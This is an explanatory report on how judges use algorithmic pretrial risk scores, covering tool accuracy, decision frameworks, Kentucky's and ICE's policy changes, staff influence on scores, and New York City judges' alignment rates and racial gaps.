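# Accountability and Feedback for Judges Who Use Algorithmic Risk Scores

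## How a risk score reaches a judge, and what it means to hold the judge accountable

A pretrial risk score estimates the chance of a particular event, usually a missed court date or a new arrest, if a court releases an arrested person before trial. The score is a number or category computed from recorded facts about that person. Many courts in the United States give these scores to the judge who decides, early in a criminal case, whether to release the accused person, release them with conditions or keep them in jail. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reports that about two thirds of the counties that answered a 2019 survey used such a score.

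The judge does not have to follow the score, or even read it. Legislatures and court systems want judges to have this discretion because no formula covers every case, but they still need a way to hold judges accountable for how well they use the score. They and the researchers who work with them have tried counting how often judges depart from the recommendation that comes with the score, requiring written reasons, measuring what happened after the decision, and showing the results to judges and the public.

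### From arrest to outcome

Daniel, an invented defendant, is thirty. Police in New York City arrest him after a fight, and the prosecutor charges him with an assault that state law classes as a violent felony. He waits up to 24 hours in a holding cell for his arraignment, the hearing at which a judge decides whether to release him. During the wait, a worker from a city-funded agency interviews him about his address and phone number and takes his criminal history from the official record, a process described in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025).

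The agency then computes Daniel's score. Everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for each of eight factors. His deductions under the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026) are as follows.

| Factor | Daniel's record | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Time since last bench warrant | Three years | 3 |
| Two or more bench warrants in five years | No | 0 |
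| Any conviction in the past year | No | 0 |
| Misdemeanor convictions in three years | One, for shoplifting | 1 |
| Felony convictions in ten years | None | 0 |
| Pending cases | None | 0 |
| Time at last two addresses | Under three years | 2 |
| Reachable by phone | Yes | 0 |

A bench warrant is the order a judge issues when someone fails to appear in court. Daniel keeps 19 points. According to the guide, 83 of every 100 people released with a score of 19 or 20 attended all their court dates.

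The recommendation depends on both the score and the charge. A score of 19 or higher leads to a recommendation of release on recognizance, meaning release on a promise to return, whatever the charge. One pending case would have lowered Daniel's score by another three points, to 16. At that score, someone charged with a misdemeanor or a nonviolent felony would still get a recommendation of release, but for Daniel, who was charged with a violent felony, the judge would be advised only to "consider all options."

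The judge, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer receive the result. Daniel's lawyer has the right to inspect the assessment, challenge it and ask for corrections, as the agency's *Release Assessment* page states. The judge hears both lawyers and then chooses between release on recognizance, supervised release, bail and remand, which is jail without bail. New York law bases this choice on whether the defendant will return to court, and does not let the judge detain someone as a danger to the public. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021) notes that the whole process usually takes a few minutes.

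Suppose the judge releases Daniel, and seven weeks later he misses a hearing. The judge issues a warrant. If police arrest him again within the year, that warrant will take five more points off his score. If the judge had instead set bail that Daniel could not pay, he would have stayed in jail and missed no hearings, so nobody would have learned whether he would have come back to court. Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels.

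Several people influenced this case before the judge did. The prosecutor chose the charge at arraignment, and the recommendation depends on that charge rather than the one at arrest. Agency staff recorded the facts. The agency wrote the formula with outside data and behavioral-science firms, and the mayor's criminal justice office helped introduce it. The judge controlled only the decision, and after Daniel was released, the outcome depended largely on Daniel.

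### The main tools

New York's tool predicts only whether a defendant will attend court. The Public Safety Assessment, which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed, predicts three outcomes: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, and many cities and counties elsewhere use it too.

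Anyone can work out the scores by hand from the points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). Daniel gets one point for a prior conviction and one for missing a court date more than two years ago, which converts to a 3 on the six-step scale for missing court. His misdemeanor gives him a 2 on the six-step scale for new arrests. For violence, he gets two points for the current charge and one for the old conviction, which is one point short of the four needed for a warning flag.

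The tool produces only the scores. Each jurisdiction turns them into recommendations using its own table, called a decision-making framework, so the same scores can lead to different advice in different counties. According to *Triage Score* (2026), the judge receives a report that lists the scores, the nine facts used to calculate them, the events in the person's record that produced those facts, and the local recommendation.

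COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is the best-known tool whose scores outsiders cannot calculate by hand. It predicts reoffending and belongs to a private company, Equivant. The think tank R Street (2023) could list only broad categories of input, such as criminal history, substance use and employment, because the company treats the specifics as proprietary.

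Most risk tools in use rest on simple, old-fashioned statistics, according to a review of the research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*. The designers of the Public Safety Assessment appear to have fitted a standard regression and rounded the results to whole numbers for easy scoring. COMPAS, so far as outsiders can reconstruct it, behaves much like a weighted sum. The review found only one working example of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

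### How well they predict

Researchers evaluate these tools mainly by a statistic called AUC, for "area under the curve," which measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen released person who missed court had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen released person who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In a hypothetical group of five released people, two missed court and three attended. The tool had estimated the risk of missing court at 40% and 10% for the two absentees, and at 30%, 20% and 5% for the three attenders. Pairing each absentee with each attender gives six pairs. The absentee at 40% ranks above all three attenders, and the absentee at 10% ranks above only the one at 5%. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.67.

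Calibration is separate from ranking. A tool is calibrated if its percentages match what happens, so that about 20 of every 100 people given a 20% risk miss court. Halving all five estimates in the example would keep every pair in the same order and leave the AUC at 0.67, but if the original percentages were right, the new ones would understate everyone's risk by half. Because New York's form gives the judge a percentage, calibration matters there at least as much as ranking. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies (checks of a tool's predictions against real outcomes) report it.

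The tools' AUCs are respectable but not high. The 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues covered 11 studies of six pretrial tools, in literature up to the end of 2018, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Newer results fall both above and below that range. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) tested the Public Safety Assessment on 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico districts and found AUCs of 0.713 for missed court, 0.678 for new arrests and only 0.584 for the violence flag. *Validation of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Pretrial Release Assessment* (Kitzmiller and Gewirtz, 2025) found a higher AUC, 0.796, for New York's tool, using cases from 2022 and 2023. The populations and outcomes differ, so the higher figure does not show that New York's tool is better designed. Policy Research, a firm that ran a three-year study of pretrial practice,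 found no tool clearly ahead of the rest. It also found that one common tool failed to predict missed court dates among Native American defendants in rural South Dakota.

AUC also doesn't show how often a "high risk" label is correct, which a judge would want to know. That depends heavily on how common the outcome is. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that, for a tool with an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of high-risk labels are correct if half of all people have the outcome, but only about 10% are if 3% have it. Arrests for violence during release are that rare in many places. In the New Mexico data, 12.7% of people with a violence flag were later arrested for violence, compared with 4.7% of those without one. The flag was informative, but it was still wrong for about seven in eight of the people flagged.

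### What it means for a judge to answer

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A judge who writes reasons that nobody reads is not accountable in this sense, and neither is one whose statistics appear in a report that leads to no questions.

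For a bail judge, nearly every part of that definition is debatable. The judge is the actor, but the forum could be an appeals court, the court's chief judge, a legislature or, in states that elect judges, the voters. The standard could be the statute, the recommendation, or the results of the judge's past decisions. The consequences could range from an awkward conversation with a colleague to a reversed order or a lost election.

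Daniel missed his hearing, but that doesn't by itself show that releasing him was a mistake. The score gave a 17% chance that he would miss at least one court date, so a judge who releases 100 people like him should expect about 17 to do so. Counting each of them against the judge rewards detention, because people in jail don't miss hearings or attract news coverage.

It is fairer to assess a judge on many decisions than on one, but the number of cases has to be large. Suppose a judge releases 20 people who each have a 17% risk of missing court. About 96% of the time, between one and seven of them will miss court by chance alone, so a judge with six absences is not necessarily worse than a judge with two. With 1,000 such releases, the expected range is proportionally much narrower, at roughly 147 to 193, and a judge well outside it should explain why. A single bad outcome can therefore justify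 asking for the judge's reasons, but it cannot by itself show that the judgment was poor.

Even with enough cases, it is hard to hold judges accountable for departing from the score. The score is advisory, so departing from it breaks no rule, and New York's statute requires judges to consider some things that the tool leaves out. Since 2022 these have included, in every case, any history of using or possessing a firearm and whether the current allegations involve serious harm. A judge who departs from the recommendation on such grounds may be following the law, whether or not those grounds predict if the defendant will return to court. Goh and colleagues acknowledge this tension but argue that the law's overall aim, getting people back to court, supports using the tool.

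Judicial independence limits the consequences. A chief judge can arrange training or circulate figures but cannot tell a colleague how to rule on Daniel. The tool also belongs to someone else, so the judge did not choose its factors and, with COMPAS, cannot examine how they combine. When a release goes wrong, the judge can say that the recommendation was to release, and the agency can answer that its form showed a 17% risk and that the decision was the judge's. Both statements would be true, and nobody would be held accountable for what happened in Daniel's case.

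Outsiders often cannot tell whether a judge used the score. Goh and colleagues had records of 251,917 New York arraignments but could not determine how often judges had considered the recommendation, since a judge may match or depart from it without ever having looked at it.

A published risk formula can also help accountability, because it at least gives everyone the same starting point for an argument. A judge working without a score still predicts, but does so privately and leaves nothing to compare the decision with. Desmarais and colleagues argue that bias is much easier to address in a tool, whose weights are visible and can be changed, than in a judge's habits.

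### Three questions about the same tool

Much of the argument about risk scores goes wrong because people use evidence about one question to answer another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and how it affects judges' decisions.

In their notation, the tool's prediction is f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts, such as Daniel's old warrant. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). U stands for informative things missing from the record, such as a sister in the courtroom who promises to drive Daniel to his hearings. ε is noise, such as his scowl or the judge's fatigue at the end of a long list. Judges can predict better than the tool by using U well, but they can also do worse by reacting to ε or weighing X differently from one day to the next.

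The AUC figures above bear only on the first question. A tool can predict tolerably well and still do no better than an experienced judge. Even a tool that predicts better than the judge may not improve the judge's decisions, because the judge may ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases. Treating a departure from the score as an error therefore requires evidence that the tool predicts better than that judge in that kind of case. Without it, the departure is only a disagreement, and the judge may be right.

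On the first question, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that existing tools have real predictive power, though the evidence is thinner than people often assume. On the second, they find mixed results. On the third, which matters most for accountability, they find that scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions.

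## How scores become recommendations, and how recommendations change decisions

A risk score is only an estimate, and someone has to choose the cut-offs in the decision-making framework that turns it into a recommendation. Suppose two counties use the same tool, which sorts people into four categories by their risk of pretrial misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest before trial).

| Category | Risk of misconduct if released | Ash County recommends | Birch County recommends |
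|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Release | Release |
| 2 | 20% | Release | Release |
| 3 | 35% | Release | Detention |
| 4 | 55% | Detention | Detention |

Ash County and Birch County agree about the risk in category 3, but Ash recommends release and Birch recommends jail. Suppose judges in both counties follow the recommendation for 100 such people. In Ash, all 100 are released, and about 35 of them miss court or are arrested again. In Birch, all 100 are jailed, which prevents those outcomes but also detains about 65 people who would have come to court and not been arrested.

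The disagreement is about how the harm of jailing one person (D) compares with the harm of one case of misconduct (M). Releasing someone with risk p carries an expected harm of p × M, so detention does less harm only when p is greater than D/M. Officials in Ash County think misconduct is twice as bad as jailing someone, so their cut-off is 50%. Officials in Birch County think it is four times as bad, so theirs is 25%. Better data could make the 35% more accurate, but no dataset contains the values of D and M. People have to decide how many days in jail are as harmful as a missed hearing, and whether to count a missed hearing as the same kind of misconduct as an assault.

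Real frameworks also include options between release and detention, such as supervision, but someone still has to pick the cut-offs. Kentucky's legislature wanted judges to demand money bail less often, so in 2011 it chose a high cut-off, recommending release without money bail for everyone who scored below 14 on a 24-point scale. This covered 90% of cases, whereas judges had been granting such releases in only 32%. Albright (2025) calculates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

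### Kentucky's natural experiment

Courts usually introduce scores and recommendations together, so it is hard to tell which changed judges' decisions. Kentucky had used risk scores since 1976 (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*) but added recommendations only in June 2011. Albright used that gap to isolate the effect of a recommendation.

Kentucky's score came from twelve yes-or-no questions. Someone who could not verify a local address (2 points) or a means of support (1), and who had a misdemeanor conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2), would have scored 7, which counted as moderate risk. A pending case would have added 7 more points, bringing the total to 14, the lowest high-risk score.

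Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level (low, moderate or high) but did not give the points. House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, 2011, required judges to consider the level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words, such as "flight risk," were enough.

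Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the formula itself did not change. The same law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Albright excluded those offenses so that a change in whom police arrested would not look like a change in how judges decided.

One comparison is between low- and moderate-risk cases, where the advice changed, and high-risk cases, where it did not. Before the law, judges waived money bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. Afterwards, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, an increase of about half. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, but the data cover less than three months of that period.

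Albright also looked at cases close to the cut-off. Someone with 13 points presents nearly the same risk as someone with 14, but only the person with 13 got the recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation did not cause all of that gap, because people with 14 points also carried the "high risk" label and more often had a felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of roughly 40% over the 16% rate at which judges waived money bail for people with 14 points.

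Even this figure may be slightly too high, because officers did not have to mention risk levels before the law, and some judges may have started hearing them only afterward. Albright checked this at the border between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The difference in judges' decisions across that border was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which implies that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation at 30% to 40% for marginal cases. An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), put it at 50%, which is the number in McKay's article.

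The easiest cases are the strongest evidence against the idea that judges were simply learning something new. About 7% of the cases involved a misdemeanor charge against someone with no risk factors at all. A judge hardly needs a label to see that such a person is low risk. Yet once the law recommended waiving money bail in these cases, the share in which judges did so rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

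### Reputational cover

Albright argues that the recommendation changed decisions by changing who would take the blame. In the model behind the study, a judge compares the expected downsides of two choices. The downside of waiving money bail is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame the judge would face for it. The downside of setting money bail is the chance that the person stays in jail multiplied by how bad the judge considers that outcome.

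Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and the judge gives the blame for it a weight of 10, so release has an expected loss of 2. The defendant also has a 50% chance of being unable to pay bail, and the judge gives jailing them a weight of 3, so setting bail has an expected loss of 1.5. The judge sets bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, so the judge can share the blame with it. If the judge's share falls from 10 to 6, the expected loss from release falls to 1.2, and the judge releases the defendant without changing the estimate of risk.

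The 2024 version of the paper called this protection "reputational cover." Albright inferred it from the pattern of decisions and did not measure it directly. The paper also offers some anecdotes, including one about judges in New York City who reportedly told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Other explanations also fit the Kentucky data. Some judges may have changed their decisions out of respect for the legislature, and others because following the recommendation spared them from giving a reason. Albright's results show that the recommendation itself affected decisions, but they are weaker evidence about why.

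### How long the effect lasted

Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), had already studied whether the same Kentucky law got more people out of jail. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose 13 percentage points in the first months after the law made risk assessment mandatory. But Stevenson found only a small increase in the share of people who left jail before trial, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose somewhat.

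These findings are compatible with Albright's. Albright measured whether judges asked for money in their first bail decision, while Stevenson also measured whether people got out of jail. Some of the people released without paying would have paid and gotten out anyway, so a large change in bail decisions can produce a small change in the jail population. Albright's 15-point figure is also an average over two years, which could hide a decline within that period.

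A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society found that, after reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, risk assessment tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, but incarceration rates barely moved. It also found "tremendous variation across judges" in how closely they followed the recommendations. Every Kentucky judge could cite a recommendation to defend a lenient decision, but some did so far more than others. The cut-off was so far from existing practice that many of the judges who didn't do this probably simply disagreed with the legislature.

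Because of this variation, a statewide average is a poor guide to any one judge's decisions. Two people with the same score and charge could also receive different bail decisions depending on which judge answered the officer's call.

### Where the blame goes

Recommendations can improve decisions by giving judges cover from criticism. Judges have a reason to lean toward detention, especially if they face election, because only mistaken releases come to light. A recommendation to release counters that incentive. A judge who already thinks release is right can order it and defend the decision by citing a public standard.

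But when a judge sheds blame, someone else has to take it. In Kentucky the legislature wrote the recommendation, and voters can remove legislators. Elsewhere a committee of court officials and consultants might choose the cut-offs without publishing them. The judge could then blame the tool, and the public would have no way to question the people who designed it. In Bovens's terms, the cut-off would have neither an actor to explain it nor a forum to demand an explanation.

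Recommendations also give judges cover for detention. A judge who jails someone on a tool's advice runs little risk of blame, while a judge who releases that person against the advice risks more blame than if the tool did not exist. Albright cites Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained, among other things, that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

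For comparison, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains noncitizens, made its risk tool's recommendations harsher in 2017. The officers who use the tool lack the independence of judges, and their supervisors can overrule them. Until June 2017, the tool could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. On June 5, ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two thirds, and the tool began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

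*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date. The chance of release, with or without a bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode the tool's detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though it now recommended detention for many more people. Supervisors offset even that small change by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release.

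ICE changed its flight-risk scores and its recommendations at the same time, so Hausman could not separate their effects. The change also influenced employees who are required to follow their managers, and independent judges might well have resisted it. Still, the case shows that an agency can make a large change in detention policy by editing its software, without publicly announcing or defending the change.

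### What staff do before the judge sees a score

Like judges, some pretrial staff try to protect themselves from blame. For *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), Sarah Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, and observed the work in eight places. Most of the interviewees were pretrial officers or supervisors, who prepare the scores and reports that judges receive. Riley found that they often shape the advice before it reaches the judge.

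Officers can affect the recommendation when they enter the facts. Virginia's tool asks whether the defendant has a job. One officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week, including people paid informally, while a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The tool also asks about a history of drug abuse, and the state manual mentions past treatment without saying how far back to look. One officer admitted to changing the answers to these two questions when a defendant was near a cutoff, to see whether the recommendation would change. The officer said that it usually didn't, and that when it did, they kept the new answer only if it seemed legitimate.

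Some defendants in Virginia get no score because the state's tool requires an interview in jail that never takes place. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff, to avoid arranging interviews, sometimes falsely reported that defendants had refused them. A public defender told Riley that courts then hold the missing interview against the defendant.

The Public Safety Assessment needs no interview, but one of its factors is prior violent convictions, so someone has to decide which local crimes count as violent. The pretrial manager of one rural county said that counties in her state interpreted the same factors differently.

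Virginia's officers can also override the recommendation itself by recording their own advice in the case system with a short justification. State guidelines limit overrides to 15% of recommendations, but officers can get around the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report without recording an override.

Their reasons often had little to do with missed hearings or new arrests. One officer opposed releasing homeless people who used heroin daily, fearing they would die. Others opposed release for people accused of rape or child sexual abuse because of how it would look if something went wrong. One of them preferred to override the computer and "let the judge override me," so that nobody could blame pretrial services.

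To protect itself, another agency began stating on every report that a computer had generated the recommendation and that it did not reflect the opinion of anyone at the agency. The agency did this after uncomfortable exchanges with prosecutors, who seemed to blame officers personally for the tool's advice.

Interviews like these cannot establish how often staff alter a score or how many defendants this affects. But they do show a problem for anyone who evaluates judges, which is that a judge who appears to follow the tool may really be following an officer who adjusted the answers. An adjustment such as a generous reading of "employed" may leave no trace, whereas a formal override leaves a record with a name on it.

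Kentucky reduces some of this variation by calculating scores in state-run call centers, where managers can train and supervise the staff. Officers there still write reports on defendants' finances and past conduct, and Riley notes that they can use those reports to steer a judge toward release or detention.

### Governing the framework

Logan Koepke and David Robinson argue in *Danger Ahead* (2018) that the frameworks for turning risk scores into recommendations contain crucial moral judgments that escape public scrutiny. They want jurisdictions to publish these frameworks, involve the affected communities in writing them, and never let them recommend detention.

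Publication is the easiest of these to defend. If Birch County publishes its table, residents can see that the county jails people at a 35% risk and can ask officials why. The county would need to publish later versions too, because an agency could change its recommendations quietly, as ICE did. Staff manuals also matter, since a public cut-off of 14 points means less when two officers would score the same person differently.

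Involving the community helps settle how to weigh the harm of jail against the harm of crime, a question that statistics alone cannot answer. The people most likely to go to jail under a harsh cut-off, or to suffer crime under a lenient one, have the best claim to a say. They will not all agree, and a court still has to decide who speaks for them and whether their views bind anyone. A consultation that officials can ignore would improve the framework's reputation without making anyone accountable for it.

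The ban on recommending detention is more contentious. Its supporters can point out that detention already carries less risk of blame for a judge than release does, and that official advice to detain adds to this imbalance. The advice would also often be wrong about the individual, just as the violence flag was wrong about most of the people flagged in New Mexico. ICE officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, although Hausman notes that bail judges in another study rejected more than half of such recommendations.

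The main argument against the ban is that judges will detain some people anyway and may choose them badly without advice. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarizes a study of one US city in which most judges did not outperform the algorithm. If that holds elsewhere, a framework that makes no recommendation in high-risk cases withholds help where a mistake can do the most damage. However, judges would still see the score under the ban and could use its prediction.

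Judges might take the lack of a recommendation as a hint to detain, particularly where most defendants get a recommendation of release. This does not seem to have happened in Kentucky, where the law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and judges waived money bail for them about as often after the law as before.

The ban also makes it harder to hold judges accountable. When a framework makes no recommendation, a judge has nothing to depart from, so a record of departures would omit the people most likely to stay in jail. A court that adopts the ban would need another check on those decisions, such as requiring a written reason for every detention.

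## Counting how often judges depart from the recommendation

An alignment rate is how often a judge follows a given recommendation. If a tool recommends release for 80 people and the judge releases 60 of them, the judge's alignment rate for release recommendations is 75%. A court can calculate this without tracking anyone after the hearing, so it is an easy place to start. Washington, D.C.'s Pretrial Services Agency uses a version of it to measure how often judges agree with the release conditions its staff recommend.

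### Harsher and more lenient departures

A single rate covering all recommendations can mislead. Suppose two judges each hear 100 cases, and the tool recommends release in 80 and detention in 20. Judge Adams releases 60 of the 80 and jails everyone else. Judge Baker releases all 100. Both follow 80 of the 100 recommendations, but Adams jails 40 people and Baker jails nobody. Separate rates show this difference, since Adams follows 75% of the release recommendations and all of the detention recommendations, while Baker follows all of the release recommendations and none of the detention recommendations.

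Judges in two large counties in the southeastern United States also departed often from the recommendations, but in opposite directions. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,486 people jailed in 2017 and 2018 in one county. Judges there followed 53% of recommendations, and 91% of their departures were more lenient. They released 55% of the people recommended for detention and jailed only 19% of those recommended for release. *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* (Copp, Casey and colleagues, 2022) covers the other county, where judges followed less than half of recommendations, by Bechtel and colleagues' account. Copp and colleagues found that judges often chose something harsher than the recommendation, frequently adding money bail, particularly for Black and Latino defendants.

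Bechtel and colleagues compared judges with pretrial staff, though, not directly with the tool. The county's decision-making framework contained no recommendation to detain. Staff could add one, and they did so for 78% of defendants, including more than half of those with the lowest possible risk score for missing court. A judge who released a defendant against the staff's advice may have been closer to the framework than the staff were.

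### What a court has to record

*Measuring for Results in Pretrial Services* (Kunkel and White, 2014) gives Virginia's pretrial agencies formulas for two rates: the share of staff recommendations that match the tool's, and the share of court decisions that match the staff's. A court needs both, though even together they may not show how often judges agree with the tool. Suppose the only options are release and detention, staff follow the tool 85% of the time, and judges follow staff 90% of the time. The judges' decisions could match the tool in anything from 75% to 95% of cases, depending on how often the recommendations they reject are ones where staff departed from the tool.

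A court should record the tool's recommendation, the staff's recommendation and the judge's decision separately, so that it can also tell whether a departing judge was harsher or more lenient than recommended. The Virginia case system that Kunkel and White describe instead had one field for whether the staff agreed with the tool and another for whether the court agreed with the staff. Those fields are enough for the two formulas, but on their own they don't show the direction of a departure.

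The National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency, lists more entries in *Measuring What Matters*, including the judge, the type of release, any money amount, the conditions, and the reason for not releasing someone. These details matter because departures vary in size. If the recommendation is release without bail, setting bail at $500 and setting it at $50,000 are both departures, but the defendant with $500 bail may be released the same day.

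It also helps to record who asked for each departure, because a table of judges' alignment rates would attribute them all to the judges, even those that prosecutors requested. *From Bright Plots to Blind Spots* draws on observations of 372 hearings in two New Jersey courts. Prosecutors asked for something other than the recommended level of monitoring in 16% of cases, and judges granted most of these requests, increasing supervision.

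### New York City's alignment rates

Goh and colleagues calculated alignment rates for 251,917 New York City arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool recommended release on recognizance for 88% of defendants, recommended against it for 9%, and advised judges to "consider all options" for the other 4%. They calculated no rate for this last group because any decision would be consistent with the advice. When the tool recommended release on recognizance, they counted both supervised release and bail as departures.

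| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges released, all cases | Judges released when the tool recommended it | Judges released when the tool recommended against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% | 4% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% | 11% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 78% | 83% | 25% |

The fourth column gives the alignment rates for release recommendations. In violent felony cases, judges followed only 30% of these recommendations. They ordered supervised release in 29% and set bail or ordered remand in 41%. Among types of violent felony, the alignment rate ranged from 48% for assault to 11% for firearm and weapons charges.

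Judges released 78% of all misdemeanor defendants, and a judge who released that share at random would have matched about 78% of the release recommendations. The 83% rate for misdemeanors is therefore not strong support for the tool. Comparing the last two columns is more informative. Judges released 83% of misdemeanor defendants when the tool recommended release and 25% when it recommended against it, so their decisions were clearly related to the recommendations. However, they could have produced that pattern without reading the form, since they knew about many of the same warrants and convictions.

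The boroughs differed most on nonviolent felonies. Judges followed 72% of release recommendations in the Bronx and 58% in Brooklyn, but only 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Bronx judges also released a third of the nonviolent felony defendants whom the tool recommended against releasing, compared with 3% to 9% in the other boroughs, so their higher rate doesn't mean they gave the tool's advice more weight. For violent felonies, the boroughs hardly differed, and judges followed 27% to 33% of release recommendations.

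Some of these differences arose because the boroughs had different defendants. For example, people charged in Manhattan were more likely to have prior convictions, pending cases and warrants. After the study controlled statistically for such differences, Staten Island's judges followed release recommendations least often. The rate was 11 percentage points higher in the Bronx and 9 points higher in Brooklyn, with Manhattan and Queens in between. The boroughs' district attorneys may also have different policies on asking for bail, which the study was not designed to measure.

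Queens changed the most between 2021 and 2023. Its judges' alignment with release recommendations fell from 38% to 27% for violent felonies, from 50% to 40% for nonviolent felonies, and from 86% to 78% for misdemeanors. A chief judge could reasonably ask why without assuming that either year's figures were right.

### Racial gaps before and after controls

In violent felony cases, the tool recommended release for 78% of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77% of white defendants. But when it recommended release, judges granted it to 26% of Black defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants. They set bail or ordered remand for 44%, 39% and 29% of these defendants, respectively.

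Goh and colleagues then controlled for borough, year, age, gender, charge, criminal history, housing and whether the defendant had a phone. The gap between Black and white defendants shrank from 17 percentage points to 9 for release, and from 15 to 6 for bail or remand. Across all charges, the gap in release after controls was 3 points.

The part of the gap that the controls removed can still be harmful. If judges give too much weight to old convictions, and Black defendants have more of them, the harm to Black defendants would appear in a statistical model as an effect of convictions rather than race. The remaining 9 points could reflect racial bias, or differences missing from the data, which did not include the specific charge. Goh and colleagues say their findings do not necessarily indicate overt bias.

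### Do judges count the same facts twice?

Goh and colleagues argue that judges give too much weight to criminal history and unstable housing, and that this widens the racial gap. Daniel, the invented defendant from the first section, lost three points for an old warrant, and the tool still recommended releasing him. A judge who then detains him because of the warrant is counting it twice, since the score already includes it.

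Among people recommended for release, judges were less likely to release those with several recent warrants, a recent conviction or a pending case. People with no current address were about half as likely to be released as people with stable housing.

This evidence fits double counting, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that judges want more certainty than the tool's designers did. The tool recommends release for everyone with 19 to 25 points, though their risk varies. About 96% of people with 25 points attended every court date, compared with 93% of those with 23 or 24. A judge who wanted more certainty would also reject more people with warrants and convictions, even while counting every fact once. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by comparing people with the same score who lost their points for different reasons.

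Double counting also can't explain the departures in the easiest cases. People with 25 points have lost none, so their score contains no deductions for a judge to count again. Yet judges released only 39% of those who faced violent felony charges. The charge itself seems to matter more, even though Goh and colleagues cite research showing that people charged with violent felonies are, if anything, more likely than others to return to court.

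Judges might defend some of these decisions by citing factors that the statute lists but the tool omits, such as firearm history, which judges have had to consider in every case since the 2022 amendments. But judges already followed only 14% of release recommendations in firearm and weapons cases in 2021, so the amendments cannot be the main reason for the low rate. The older parts of the statute might justify some departures, but the data cannot show which ones.

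The data also cannot show whether the judges looked at the recommendation. Goh and colleagues suggest observing hearings or surveying judges to find out. Interviews elsewhere give reason to doubt that they did. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing tool, which they described in terms such as "useless" and "a non-thing." Some of their sentences would have matched its advice anyway. Judges may also use a score selectively. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large courts, found that they invoked scores in some pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A judge who does this will appear to follow the tool in the cases where it supports a harsh decision.

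### Differences between individual judges

Citywide and borough averages can hide large differences between judges. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research organization RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Departures often happened because judges penalized criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool did.

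Judges' ages, their previous occupations and the areas they represented all helped predict how often they followed the tool. But half of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers observed about the judges, so much of the difference is luck from a defendant's point of view.

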